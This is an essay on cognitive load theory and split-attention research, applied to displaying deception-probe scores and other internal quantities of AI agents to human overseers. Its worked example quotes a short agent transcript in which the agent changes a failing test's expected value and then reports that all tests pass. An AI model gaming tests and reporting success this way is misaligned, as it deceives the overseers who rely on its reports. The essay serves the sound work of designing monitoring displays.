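# Cognitive load theory and the display of AI agents' internal quantities to human overseers

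## Hidden quantities, human overseers and the limits of working memory

Cognitive load theory derives advice about teaching materials from the observation that people can hold and combine only a few unfamiliar pieces of information at once. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, date its first full description, by John Sweller of the University of New South Wales, to 1988. One of its best-known predictions is that people should understand two related pieces of information better when they see them together than when they must look for each in a different place. The same problem arises for anyone who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human help. Much of what a supervisor might want to know about an agent comes as numbers, which often appear separately from the agent's words.

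A reviewer checking a coding agent's work might have two windows open. One shows the agent's transcript, which is several hundred sentences long, and the other shows a chart of an internal signal associated with deception, plotted against position in the transcript. If the line spikes near position 4,100, the reviewer has to read the position off the axis, keep it in mind, scroll through the transcript, find the sentence that contains it, and then remember the height of the spike while judging whether the sentence is dishonest. Only the last step bears on the agent's honesty, and the others are needed only because the chart and the transcript are in separate windows.

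The scores in the chart are hidden quantities, values inside or about an AI system that its ordinary output does not show. The reviewer is an overseer, a person responsible for noticing, judging or stopping what the system does.

### Where the hidden quantities come from

Most current agents run on a language model, which processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers arithmetically, based on the earlier tokens. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats.

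An activation is therefore identified by its token and layer. Other hidden quantities belong to larger units, and the unit determines what a designer could display the number beside.

| Hidden quantity | Where it comes from | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's final step, which assigns a probability to every possible next token | One token |
| Probe score | A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations | One token at one layer, or an average over a passage |
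| Feature activation | A second network that rewrites the activations as a mix of a few learned patterns, or features; the value is the strength of one feature | One token, usually at one layer |
| Stated confidence | The model's own text, when someone asks it for a figure such as "90% sure" | One answer or claim |
| Plan progress | The agent's task list, or software that compares finished steps with planned ones | The whole run |

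The finest-grained of these values quickly become numerous. A transcript of 5,000 tokens from a model with 60 layers has 300,000 combinations of token and layer, and a team that fitted a probe at every layer would have a score for each. The names can also mislead. A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true.

### What an overseer may be trying to do

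A new member of a monitoring team might spend a week studying past runs to learn which features tend to become active before an agent goes off task. This learning has succeeded if the person later remembers the pattern and recognises it in a new case. Reviewers checking finished work have a different task. They have the complete transcript, can move back and forth in it, and succeed if they find any fault in the work. An overseer watching a running agent has to follow a changing display and notice trouble early enough to stop it.

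Sweller and his collaborators developed cognitive load theory for learning. Its experiments typically end by testing retention (memory of what the material stated) or transfer (use of that knowledge in a new context). Sweller and colleagues distinguish the theory from models of mental workload, which deal with performance at work, although they note that the two share several principles. A layout that helps students could well help reviewers for the same reason, but students' test scores cannot establish that, and they are even weaker evidence about people who supervise live systems under time pressure.

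### Working memory and what fills it

Working memory is the small, short-lived store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. Psychologists disagree about its size. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two standard estimates, George Miller's of about seven units and Nelson Cowan's of about four. The limit may be lower, possibly two or three, when a person has to relate new units to one another, according to *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024). People also lose new information quickly unless they rehearse it, and the reviewer faces this problem while scrolling towards position 4,100.

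These limits apply to unfamiliar information. Long-term memory stores knowledge in schemas, organised structures that let a person treat many details as one thing, and working memory has no known limit when it draws on them. Sweller and colleagues trace the idea to Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, published in 1946, which attributed skill to players' memory of board positions and the best move for each. Similarly, a fluent English reader takes in the word "characteristics" as a single item, while someone just learning the alphabet sees a row of squiggles. An analyst who has read many agent transcripts may likewise recognise "edits the test, then reports success" at a glance, where a newcomer has to assemble it from separate steps.

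How much a task demands depends on its element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a person must hold in mind together because each makes sense only in relation to the others. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) distinguish this from difficulty in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. The symbols of the chemical elements are hard to learn because there are so many, but a student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. To solve a/b = c for a, however, the student multiplies both sides by b and cancels b on the left, and each step makes sense only in relation to the others. Chen and colleagues count the symbols, the operations and the reasons for them, and get 28 interacting elements for a novice and 1 for an expert who knows the whole procedure.

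The count thus depends on both the material and the reader. It is also an estimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can measure exactly what a person already knows. Small differences in the count are unlikely to show up in experimental results. Most of their examples come from mathematics and other well-structured tasks, but the idea still helps distinguish between kinds of AI display. An overseer can read a list of task labels ("done", "done", "waiting") one entry at a time, whereas a probe score of 0.91 means little without the sentence it belongs to, the concept the probe detects and the normal range of its scores.

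### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Intrinsic load is the mental work that comes from the subject itself, given what the person already knows. It changes only if the subject changes or the person learns more. Extraneous load is mental work caused by how information is presented. For the reviewer in the opening case, deciding whether a sentence is deceptive imposes intrinsic load, and matching chart positions to sentences imposes extraneous load. Both draw on the same working memory, so reducing the matching should leave the reviewer more capacity to judge the sentences.

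Layout should therefore matter most when the subject is demanding. Chen and colleagues cite four experiments from 1994 in which Sweller and Paul Chandler taught people to use computer programs. Layout had large effects when the material was high in element interactivity and none when it was low.

Interpretability research, which tries to make the workings of AI models understandable to people, has paid little attention to readers' cognitive limits. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis* cites an extensive survey of interpretability methods in which neither "cognition" nor "cognitive" appears. The paper's example is a diagram of a small model that predicts depression from how a person walks. The whole diagram shows every connection and is hard to read. Enlarging it makes it legible, but the reader may then have to divide attention between several partial views. The paper argues from the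 theory and uses the diagrams as illustrations. It does not measure how well overseers read them.

The theory once had a third kind of load. In 1998 Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas described germane load as the load that learning itself imposes, and assumed that it replaced any extraneous load that better materials removed. Total load should then have stayed the same, but numerous studies found that it fell. The three researchers therefore dropped germane load as a separate source, and the term now refers to the share of working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load.

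Not everyone has moved from three kinds of load to two. *Evidence-based teaching* (Paridon, 2026) still adds up three. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that used the four most common questionnaires, and its results seem to favour three kinds over two. The two-part version is easier to apply to a monitoring display because the designer only has to decide which work belongs to the subject and which to the layout. That decision depends on the overseer's job. Working out which layer a score came from is part of the subject for an overseer who is studying how layers differ, but overhead for one who wants to know whether the agent cheated.

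### Measuring load

Many of the experiments behind cognitive load theory did not measure load. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often used the theory to design a teaching technique, then took better test results as support for the theory. Better results may have other causes, so a separate measure of load is valuable.

Researchers usually measure cognitive load with rating scales. Fred Paas introduced the standard nine-point scale in 1992, on which people rate how much mental effort they invested. These ratings are easy to collect and sensitive to small differences, but they depend on when the researcher asks, because a single rating at the end is higher than the average of ratings given after each task. A single number also cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load. Longer questionnaires are designed to separate them. Krieglstein and colleagues found that the items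 within each scale of these questionnaires agree well with one another, but that the relations between the kinds of load partly contradict the theory. They suggest that people may be unable to tell a complex subject from a complex presentation of it.

A secondary task measures cognitive load less directly. The person does something small while studying the material, such as tapping a rhythm with one foot, and a less regular rhythm suggests that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The tapping itself adds load, so the method is awkward to use with someone watching a live system.

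Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Ayres, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*, reviewed 33 experiments in which people solved tasks of varying complexity. Eye measures were the most sensitive of the bodily measures, ahead of those from the heart and lungs, skin, and brain. Subjective ratings had the highest validity, and Ayres and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure. High load makes people switch more often between areas of a static display but less often in a changing one. Frequent jumps between transcript and chart could therefore indicate strain in a reviewer of finished work but the opposite in someone following a live feed.

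The measures can disagree because they respond to different things. A rating is a judgement from memory about a whole task, while pupils react from moment to moment, and to screen brightness as well as effort. Performance can hold steady while people work harder to maintain it. In *Task-irrelevant decorative pictures increase cognitive load during text processing*, Scharinger (2024) put decorative pictures beside texts. Brain recordings and, to some extent, effort ratings indicated higher load, but readers learned as much as they did without the pictures. Harder tasks do not always widen the pupils, either. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty, where players also felt most engaged.

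The study closest to an overseer's job is *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, by Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015). They had 150 people watch for threats, for changes in the scene, or for both, in a simulation of operating an unmanned ground vehicle, and recorded brain activity, heart activity, eye movements and ratings. Individual measures were reliable, and several varied with the demands of the scenarios, but the researchers found no general workload factor underlying all the measures. A claim that a monitoring display "reduces cognitive load" is therefore incomplete without the measure used, and a reviewer who feels less strain has not necessarily caught more faults.

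### Separate displays, integrated displays and overlays

A separate display shows information in its own panel, table or screen, away from the thing it refers to. An integrated display places each piece of information on or beside the thing it refers to. An overlay is an integrated display drawn on the object or on the view of it, such as a temperature reading that a headset projects onto a pipe.

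Suppose an agent has written three sentences, and a probe for cheating on tests gives them average scores of 0.08, 0.91 and 0.34. A separate display prints the text and puts the scores in a table:

> I read the failing test. I changed the expected value to match the output. All tests now pass.

| Sentence | Probe score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

An integrated display puts each score after its sentence:

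> I read the failing test. [0.08] I changed the expected value to match the output. [0.91] All tests now pass. [0.34]

An overlay marks the sentences themselves, usually with a background colour that darkens as the score rises. Here bold type stands in for the darkest shade:

> I read the failing test. **I changed the expected value to match the output.** All tests now pass.

The overlay is the quickest to scan but less precise, because few readers could tell a shade for 0.91 from a shade for 0.85. The choice hardly matters for three sentences, but with several hundred, a reader of the separate display has to repeatedly find a row, remember its number and score, and count or scroll to the right sentence. *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) attributes the disadvantage of separate layouts to this switching and to the effort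 of keeping one item in mind while looking for the other. The two meta-analyses it cites both found that people learn better from integrated layouts.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a learner studying a geometry problem has to process about eight elements when the solution steps are separate from the diagram. Most of these elements are involved in searching for the angles the steps refer to. When the steps are written on the diagram, there may be only two elements.

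## The split-attention effect and what causes it

The split-attention effect is the tendency of people to learn less when two sources they must combine to understand a subject are separated in space or time. Researchers who follow Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning call the spatial version the spatial contiguity effect, and the two names cover largely the same experiments.

### How separation adds work

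A reader with two separate sources reads an item in one, holds it in working memory, searches the other for the corresponding item, checks that the two match, and then combines them. Cognitive load theory counts every step except combining as extraneous load, because only combining is part of understanding the subject. Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020) explain in *The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect* that greater distance between the sources should increase this load, because a longer search means keeping the first item in mind for longer.

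Suppose a diagram of a bicycle pump has six numbered parts and a key below it that gives their names. To learn the name of part 4, the reader finds 4 in the key, reads "inlet valve", and then finds part 4 in the diagram again. That makes two searches for one part and twelve for all six. The reader must remember the number during the first search and both the number and the name during the second.

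The reader then comes to an explanatory sentence: "Pushing the handle closes the inlet valve and opens the outlet valve." For each of the three names, the reader must find the number in the key and then the part in the diagram, which makes six searches. During the last search, the reader is holding five items in mind: the two parts already found, what the sentence says about them, the third name, and its number.

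With the names on the diagram, the reader can learn all six without searching between sources. Reading the sentence still takes three searches, because the reader has to find each part. But the reader no longer has to remember a number, so they hold at most four items in mind, one fewer than before. That difference matters if working memory holds only about four. These counts are rough, because a reader may remember where a part was and skip a search, and someone who knows pumps does not need the key.

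### The first experiments

John Sweller's group came across the effect while studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. In several areas of mathematics, students had learned more from worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. In 1988 Tarmizi and Sweller found that conventional worked examples in geometry, which kept the solution steps apart from the diagram, did little for students. The examples became effective once the steps were placed on the diagram.

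*Spatially Distributed Instructions Improve Learning Outcomes and Efficiency* (Jang, Schunn and Nokes, 2011) describes a 1990 study in which Ward and Sweller found the same pattern with problems about moving and colliding objects. For homework, one group of students solved ordinary problems, another studied conventional worked examples, and a third studied worked examples with the text integrated into the diagrams. The third group solved more test problems and made fewer errors than the other two. The group with conventional worked examples did no better than the group with only problems, so the conventional layout had cancelled the whole benefit of seeing the solution.

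Paul Chandler and Sweller extended the work to electrical engineering and biology in 1991 and published another study in 1992. Two conditions for the effect emerged from these and later papers: neither source should make sense without the other, and the material should be high in element interactivity. Jang and colleagues note that a separate display may be good enough, or even best, if the sources are independent. Combining sources can do harm when one merely repeats the other, which is known as the redundancy effect.

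An agent's transcript and its probe scores only partly meet the first condition, because a reader needs a transcript sentence to interpret its score but can understand the sentence alone. An overseer checking whether the agent finished the job needs only the transcript, so the theory gives no reason to expect that integrating the scores into it would help. Checking whether the probe has detected real deception requires both the transcript and the scores.

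In a 1996 experiment closer to office work, Cerpa, Chandler and Sweller taught people to use a computer program, either from a printed manual beside the computer or with the instructions and exercises together on the screen. People who had everything on the screen did better than both those who used the manual and another group that had the improved training software but still worked from the manual.

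### How large the effect is

Paul Ginns published the first meta-analysis in 2006, covering separation in both space and time. *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure* (Beege et al., 2019) gives its average effect as d = 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.02. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means the average learner with integrated material scores higher than about 80% of those with separate material.

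Ginns found a much larger effect for complex material (0.78) than for simple material (0.28), and the smaller figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both figures are below the overall average, so this breakdown probably left some studies out. The difference fits the theory, because a reader of simple material has enough spare working memory to do the searching.

A later and larger analysis, *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018), pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.63 (g is d corrected for small samples). With an effect of that size, the average learner with integrated material would score higher than about 74% of learners with separated material. The effect appeared both on paper and on computers but was larger on paper. Overseers of AI work on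 screens, so the overall average may overestimate the effect for them, even before allowing for the difference between studying and supervising.

The studies were also small, with an average of 42 people per comparison. With two groups of 21, a difference has to reach about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If experiments that found smaller differences were less likely to be published, the average of the published results would overstate the effect. Failed replications in the past few years make that more plausible.

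### Recent failures to find it

Both meta-analyses predate most of these failures. Cammeraat and colleagues reused a lesson on car brakes with which Johnson and Mayer had found the effect in 2012. Students who saw the text integrated into the picture did no better on retention or transfer tests than students who saw it separately, and the two groups' ratings of their effort did not differ.

*Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (Zhang, de Koning and Paas, 2024) follows up two earlier experiments from the same laboratory that used printed materials. In those experiments, an integrated layout helped students who read from a sheet slightly larger than A3 but not students who read the same material on A4. Perhaps a small integrated diagram is so crowded that finding anything in it takes as much work as switching between sources.

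To test this, they had 146 university students spend 12 minutes with a page about the nephron, the working unit of the kidney. The page was either about 50 or about 33 centimetres wide on the screen, with the text either on the picture or apart from it. Average scores on the comprehension test, out of 24, were as follows:

| Size on screen | Separate text | Integrated text |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.4 | 10.0 |
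| Small | 9.2 | 9.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were those in retention or ratings of extraneous load. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.63 more than nine times in ten. One weakness is that the test had four options per question, so guessing alone would earn about 6 points. Most students seem to have learned little, which may have left little for the layout to improve. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the change from paper to screen may have mattered, and that students may have been familiar enough with both sizes to have their own ways of coping.

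Other recent experiments have found the effect. Skulmowski (2023), in *Realistic details impact learners independently of split-attention effects*, asked people to learn anatomical names from pictures, with the names either beside the parts or some distance away. In one experiment, 125 people had 90 seconds to learn 16 names in the knee, and in the other, 152 people had 60 seconds to learn 15 names in the stomach. In both, people remembered fewer names when the names were further from the parts. The difference was roughly equivalent to a d of 0.7, in line with the meta-analyses.

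Differences in study time may explain the contrast. Skulmowski's participants had four to six seconds per name, so each second of searching took up a large share of their study time, while Zhang's students had 12 minutes for one page. This remains a guess because neither study varied the time limit. It would also explain why layout mattered to Skulmowski's participants, even though the theory predicts that it should hardly matter when people learn which name goes with which part, a task that is low in element interactivity, much like learning chemical symbols. If the guess is right, layout would matter more to someone following a running agent than to a reviewer with plenty of time.

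### Whether distance does the harm

If searching and holding information in memory cause the effect, a wider gap between the sources should make it worse. Pouw, Rop, de Koning and Paas tested this with three experiments in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (2019). In the first two, people compared two items placed at varying distances apart while doing a second task that occupied visual working memory.

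When both items were pictures, a greater distance between them reduced performance on the second task but did not slow the comparison. When one was a picture and the other was text, a greater distance slowed the comparison but did not affect the second task. Cammeraat and colleagues later wrote that both experiments had shown higher load and slower integration, but each had shown only one of these effects.

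The third experiment used a real lesson on how the nervous system transmits information. Some students saw the text integrated into the picture, and others saw it separately, either near the picture or far from it. Eye tracking showed that students with separate text looked back and forth between text and picture less often than students with integrated text. Placing the separate text farther away did not reduce this further, and all three groups did equally well on the test. Pouw and colleagues concluded that distance affects how people process material but is probably not enough on its own to affect what they learn.

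The separate versions in that lesson contained cues linking the text to the picture, and these might have made up for the distance. Cammeraat and colleagues therefore varied both the distance and the cues. They gave 107 students a 73-word text and a picture of the braking system, separated by 10 or 410 pixels, with or without matching colours for the words and the parts they named. Neither the distance nor the colours affected transfer scores or rated effort. The same lesson then produced no split-attention effect, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell from it how distance or colour changes the effect.

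Placing related information closer together can even impair learning. Beege and colleagues gave 98 students a picture of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, with 21 labels joined to its parts by lines that averaged about 2, 4 or 7 centimetres. Students with the middle distance did best on the transfer test and reported the lowest extraneous load. In a second experiment, 85 students studied a heat engine at nearly the same three distances, and those with the middle distance again did best, this time on retention as well.

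Beege and colleagues' proposed explanation is that moving labels closer to a picture also moves them closer to one another, so a reader's eye slips from a label to an unrelated neighbour. With 21 labels there are many such neighbours, and the same could happen on a screen that attaches several scores to every word.

The synapse experiment also had a group whose text was entirely separate from the picture, and this group did no worse than the others. The separate text listed the steps of the process in order, whereas the integrated labels were scattered across the picture beside the parts they described. Integrating the text saved the students some searching but lost the order of the steps. An agent's transcript is already in order, so placing scores after each sentence would keep that order, while placing them on a diagram of the model's layers would not.

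Moving a chart a few centimetres closer to the transcript it describes will probably not help much, because the reader still has to work out which point on the chart belongs to which sentence.

### Whether load is the cause

A more direct test of the theory's explanation is whether people report or show lower cognitive load with integrated material. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed 41 comparisons that had measured load. The comparisons largely failed to support the explanation, and the review found no compelling evidence that integrated layouts changed any measure of load. Two years earlier, the same researchers had found that integrated layouts clearly benefited learning.

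Their alternative explanation is that an integrated layout encourages people to do more of the useful work of relating words to pictures. This is hard to distinguish from the original explanation. If a better layout frees some working memory and the reader uses all of it to think harder about the subject, total effort stays the same, and a single question about effort would not detect the change. The questionnaires that try to separate the kinds of load may not settle the matter either, given the doubts Krieglstein and colleagues raised about them.

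Secondary tasks avoid the need for questionnaires, but their results have not supported the explanation either. Zhang and colleagues took their kidney lesson from a 2009 experiment by Cierniak, Scheiter and Gerjets, who reported an advantage for the integrated version but no difference between the layouts in secondary-task performance.

Skulmowski found large differences in rated load, especially in the stomach experiment. One of the three statements participants rated was "it was exhausting to find the important information". People who have just searched for names under a short time limit will naturally agree with that. Their agreement confirms that they had to search, but it does not establish that searching overloaded their working memory.

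So the benefit of integration has better support than the usual explanation, that it reduces cognitive load. Anyone testing an integrated monitoring display therefore has to measure how many faults overseers catch. Overseers may catch more faults even if they report no less effort, and a drop in reported effort may come with no more faults caught.

### Spread out or stacked

Integration is not always possible. An overseer may need a transcript, a task list, a log of file changes and a set of scores, and no single layout could hold them all and stay readable. The sources then have to be displayed separately. Jang and colleagues compared spread displays, where all the sources are visible side by side, with stacked displays, where they lie on top of one another and only the top one is visible.

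The participants were psychology students learning to analyse data with Excel and the statistics program SPSS. After two weeks of lessons, they analysed a new set of data using four-part instructions. Half of them had the four parts side by side on one large page, and the others had them on four ordinary pages stapled together. The students then took a closed-book test.

In the first study, which analysed results from 50 students, those with the spread instructions finished 6.6 minutes sooner and were just as accurate. They asked for help less often and scored almost 10 percentage points higher on the test (d = 0.63). But the large page might have been more interesting because it was unusual, and its pictures were slightly smaller. The second study therefore compared the large page with a copy cut into four strips and stapled together, so that both versions were unusual and had identical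 content. Among 46 students, those with the spread version still finished 3.6 minutes sooner, and their advantage on the test was about the same (d = 0.67). The tests were short and not very reliable, but both studies found the same pattern.

Neither the narrowness of sharp vision nor the time spent turning pages explains the result. Sharp vision covers only about one degree of the visual field, so a reader takes in one small area at a time however the pages are arranged. In an earlier experiment, Jang and Schunn counted page turns on video and found that page turning accounted for only 30 seconds of a six-minute difference.

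Jang and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is the effort of looking again. A second look at a spread page takes an eye movement, but in a stack the reader has to stop and find the right page, so memorising more and checking less becomes worthwhile. A 1995 study by Ballard and colleagues supports this. It found that people copying from one place to another preferred to glance back repeatedly when the places were close together, and relied more on memory when they were further apart.

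Students with stacked instructions rated the work as more demanding. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the effect of layout on test scores was no longer statistically significant, though it did not disappear. They take this to mean that load explains part of the benefit of the spread layout. They also propose that information takes more effort to access as displays go from integrated to spread to stacked, and that the split-attention effect grows along with that effort. Their studies had no integrated version, so their data cover only the step from spread to stacked.

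Two experiments that Jang and colleagues describe used tasks more like an overseer's. In 2008 Olive and colleagues had people summarise documents on a computer, with the documents and the notepad shown either together or alternately. People who saw them alternately took longer and responded more slowly to tones played at random moments, so here a secondary task did show a difference in load. In 2001 Jennifer Wiley gave students historical sources in a browser with either one window or two. Those with two windows correctly answered more questions that required inference.

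Much monitoring software stacks information in tabs. If opening a "scores" tab hides the transcript, the reader is in the same position as the students with stapled pages, and has to remember a sentence while looking for its score, or the reverse. Small screens make this more likely because they can't fit both. None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that two panes side by side would be better than two tabs wherever the screen has room.

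When a score pops up beside the sentence an overseer points at, the overseer doesn't have to work out which sentence it belongs to. But the score disappears when the pointer moves on, so an overseer who wants to know whether sentence 40 scored higher than sentence 12 has to remember one of the numbers. A pop-up may also cover the next sentence, so that the overseer can't see both at once. Pop-ups would suit someone checking one suspicious sentence better than someone looking for a pattern across a whole run.

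Spreading information out could help an overseer mainly by saving time. Jang and colleagues found no difference in accuracy while students could see the instructions, and the higher test scores came afterwards, when the instructions were gone. Jang and Schunn also found a large time saving and no change in accuracy in their earlier experiments. The saving disappeared when the task did not require combining the sources.

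### Separation in time

Two sources can be separated in time even when they appear in the same spot on a screen. The reader may have nothing to search for, but has to keep the first source in mind until the second one appears. LearnLab's *Contiguity*, a reference page from a research centre on learning, calls the remedy temporal contiguity, which means showing related material at the same time instead of one piece after another.

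A stack of pages separates information in time as well as space, because a reader looking at one page cannot see the others. But the reader can go back and find each piece of information in the same place as before. Jang and colleagues contrast this with animations, in which earlier information disappears and getting it back may take several clicks and some waiting.

A live feed of an agent's actions is more like the animation. If a monitoring system needs 20 seconds to score each message and the agent writes a new one every five seconds, four more messages will have arrived by the time a high score appears, and the overseer will be reading the latest. Placing the score beside the original message would integrate the two in space, but the message may have scrolled out of sight, and the overseer would have to stop following the agent to scroll back. An alert that repeated the suspicious sentence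 next to its score would show both at the same time.

Someone reviewing a finished run does not have this problem, because every score is ready before they start reading. The delay matters only while the agent is working, when an overseer can still stop it.

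## Overlaying measurements on real equipment

Most experiments on split attention used printed or on-screen lessons, which don't change while the student reads. Augmented reality (AR), which adds computer images to a person's view of the real world, allows a test that is closer to monitoring. Through a headset or a tablet's camera view, a student can watch a reading change above a piece of equipment.

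A resistor looks the same whether the voltage across it is 2 volts or 6. Like a probe score, the voltage can only be seen with an instrument, belongs to one part of a larger system, and can change from moment to moment. Experiments in which students see such readings overlaid on laboratory equipment are the closest educational research comes to testing whether people should see a hidden quantity displayed on the object it belongs to. But the students had only a few readings to follow, and the experiments mainly measured what they understood afterwards.

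### Experiments in the physics laboratory

A group of German researchers in physics education and psychology has run several of these experiments. In one, published in 2020, students in a graded university course studied heat conduction with smart glasses that displayed the measurements over the apparatus. *Augmented Reality for Presenting Real-Time Data During Students’ Laboratory Work* (Thees, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2022) states that these students reported lower extraneous load than students with traditional, separate materials. The effect was medium-sized, and the overlay did not harm learning.

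Traditional materials can separate information in time as well as in space. In an ordinary circuit experiment, students measure one component after another and have to remember the earlier readings. An overlay that shows every reading at once removes both separations.

In the group's next experiments, all students saw live readings. They built electric circuits from boxes containing resistors, and a sensor in each box sent voltage and current readings to a display. Some students saw a small dial and a number above each box, while the others saw the same dials and numbers in a grid on a tablet. All of them built three series circuits and three parallel ones, turned the supply voltage up and down, and answered questions about how the readings at different components were related.

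*The use of augmented reality to foster conceptual knowledge acquisition in STEM* (Altmeyer, Kapp and colleagues, 2020) reports the first of these experiments, which used tablets for both displays. It tested 50 university students from subjects that don't deal with circuits. On a 13-question test of how circuits work, students with the overlay answered on average 0.84 more questions correctly after the laboratory work than before it, while students with the grid answered 0.28 fewer.

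That result is less secure than it looks. The study used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and obtained p = 0.034. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Roughly two-thirds of the gap arose because the grid group got worse at questions about series circuits while the overlay group stayed the same. Both groups improved on parallel circuits, by 0.84 questions with the overlay and 0.48 with the grid. It is hard to see why an hour with the grid would make anyone worse at series circuits, so chance may have played a part.

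The two groups did equally well on a transfer test, and their ratings of cognitive load did not differ. Both rated extraneous load close to the bottom of the scale, so the overlay had little to reduce.

Thees and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 107 engineering students and replaced the tablet overlay with a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset with transparent lenses. This left the students' hands free, and the researchers expected the overlay to do better still. Instead, the grid group did better on the two measures closest to what the students had practised. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

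| Measure | Overlay, before | Overlay, after | Grid, before | Grid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the kinds of circuit they had built | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Questions on other circuits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Matching a circuit to its measurements | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The grid's advantages in the first and third rows were statistically significant but small (d = 0.31 for each). The overlay group also rated extraneous load slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1), but this difference was not significant at the researchers' corrected threshold.

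The second row shows the opposite pattern. Both groups got worse at questions about circuits they had not built, but the overlay group's score fell less and ended 0.12 higher. This gap is larger than the grid group's lead of 0.08 on the familiar circuits, but the researchers did not test it separately, and the groups did not differ over all ten questions about concepts. The grid seems to have taught students more about the circuits they built, but perhaps left them less able to answer questions about others. Thees and colleagues suggest that practising only simple circuits may have activated common misconceptions. If the grid made simple patterns easier to learn, it may also have made them easier to apply where they do not hold, but the experiment cannot establish this.

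The layout made almost no difference during the laboratory work, when the readings were still in view. The overlay group answered 91% of the workbook questions correctly and the grid group 92%. The tablet experiment had the same result, with both groups averaging about 34 out of 36. These questions were easy, so a difference could hardly have appeared. Still, an overseer normally judges an agent with the display in view, so the workbook scores are at least as relevant as the later tests.

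Two further experiments found no effect of the layout on load or learning. In *The Effects of Augmented Reality*, Kapp, Thees and colleagues tested the headset and the grid in a graded laboratory course with 56 biology students, who worked in pairs on eight circuits. This time the researchers predicted that the grid would give better results. Scores on a test of concepts rose from 0.40 to 0.53 with the grid and from 0.39 to 0.48 with the overlay, a difference that chance could easily explain. With groups of 29 and 27, a difference had to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant, so the test could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the headset experiment. The researchers also suggest that partners may have helped each other, evening out any difference in load.

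The other experiment involved 114 primary school children, aged nine on average, who used tablets fixed in position and light bulbs instead of resistors. Altmeyer, Brünken and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cognitive Learner Prerequisites for Cognitive Load and Learning Outcomes*, report that the children learned about as much with either display.

Across the four circuit experiments, then, the overlay came out ahead once and behind once, and twice there was no difference.

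### Mapping and comparing

Thees and colleagues explain the headset result by distinguishing two tasks. One is mapping a reading to the component it came from, and the other is comparing readings with one another. (They call these global and local coherence formation, respectively.) An overlay makes mapping easy because each number is already on its component, while a grid makes comparing easy because the numbers are next to each other.

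Suppose a student connects resistors of 100, 200 and 300 ohms in series to a 12-volt supply. The total resistance is 600 ohms, so the current is 12 ÷ 600 = 0.02 amperes, and it is the same everywhere in the circuit. The voltage across each resistor is the current multiplied by its resistance:

| Resistor | Voltage at 12 V | Voltage at 6 V |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ohms | 2 V | 1 V |
| 200 ohms | 4 V | 2 V |
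| 300 ohms | 6 V | 3 V |

The student is supposed to discover that the voltages add up to the supply voltage and divide in the same proportions as the resistances. Either column shows both patterns at a glance. With an overlay, the same three numbers appear above three separate boxes on a bench, connected by cables. The student has to look at one box, remember the 2, find the next box, remember the 4, and so on. When the student turns the supply down to 6 volts, all three numbers change and the student has to start over.

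Mapping, by contrast, takes little effort in a circuit like this. Kapp and colleagues point out that students could easily remember where each component was because the circuits had so few. The overlay therefore saved students little effort on mapping, while adding to the work that mattered.

A different task would favor the overlay instead. If the 200-ohm resistor burns out and breaks the circuit, the full 12 volts appears across it and the other two read zero. Someone who has to replace the faulty part needs to know which box shows 12 volts. An overlay displays the reading on the box itself, while a grid names a component that the person still has to find. The difference is trivial with three boxes on the bench but might not be with fifty. None of the circuit experiments included such a task.

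An overseer of an AI agent must map a high probe score to its sentence to decide whether it reflects a real attempt to deceive, and compare it with the scores of other sentences to decide whether it is unusual for this agent. If the explanation is right, marking scores on the transcript would help with the first decision and could hinder the second. This prediction is based on students who had three or four readings, and a long transcript would make both mapping and comparing harder.

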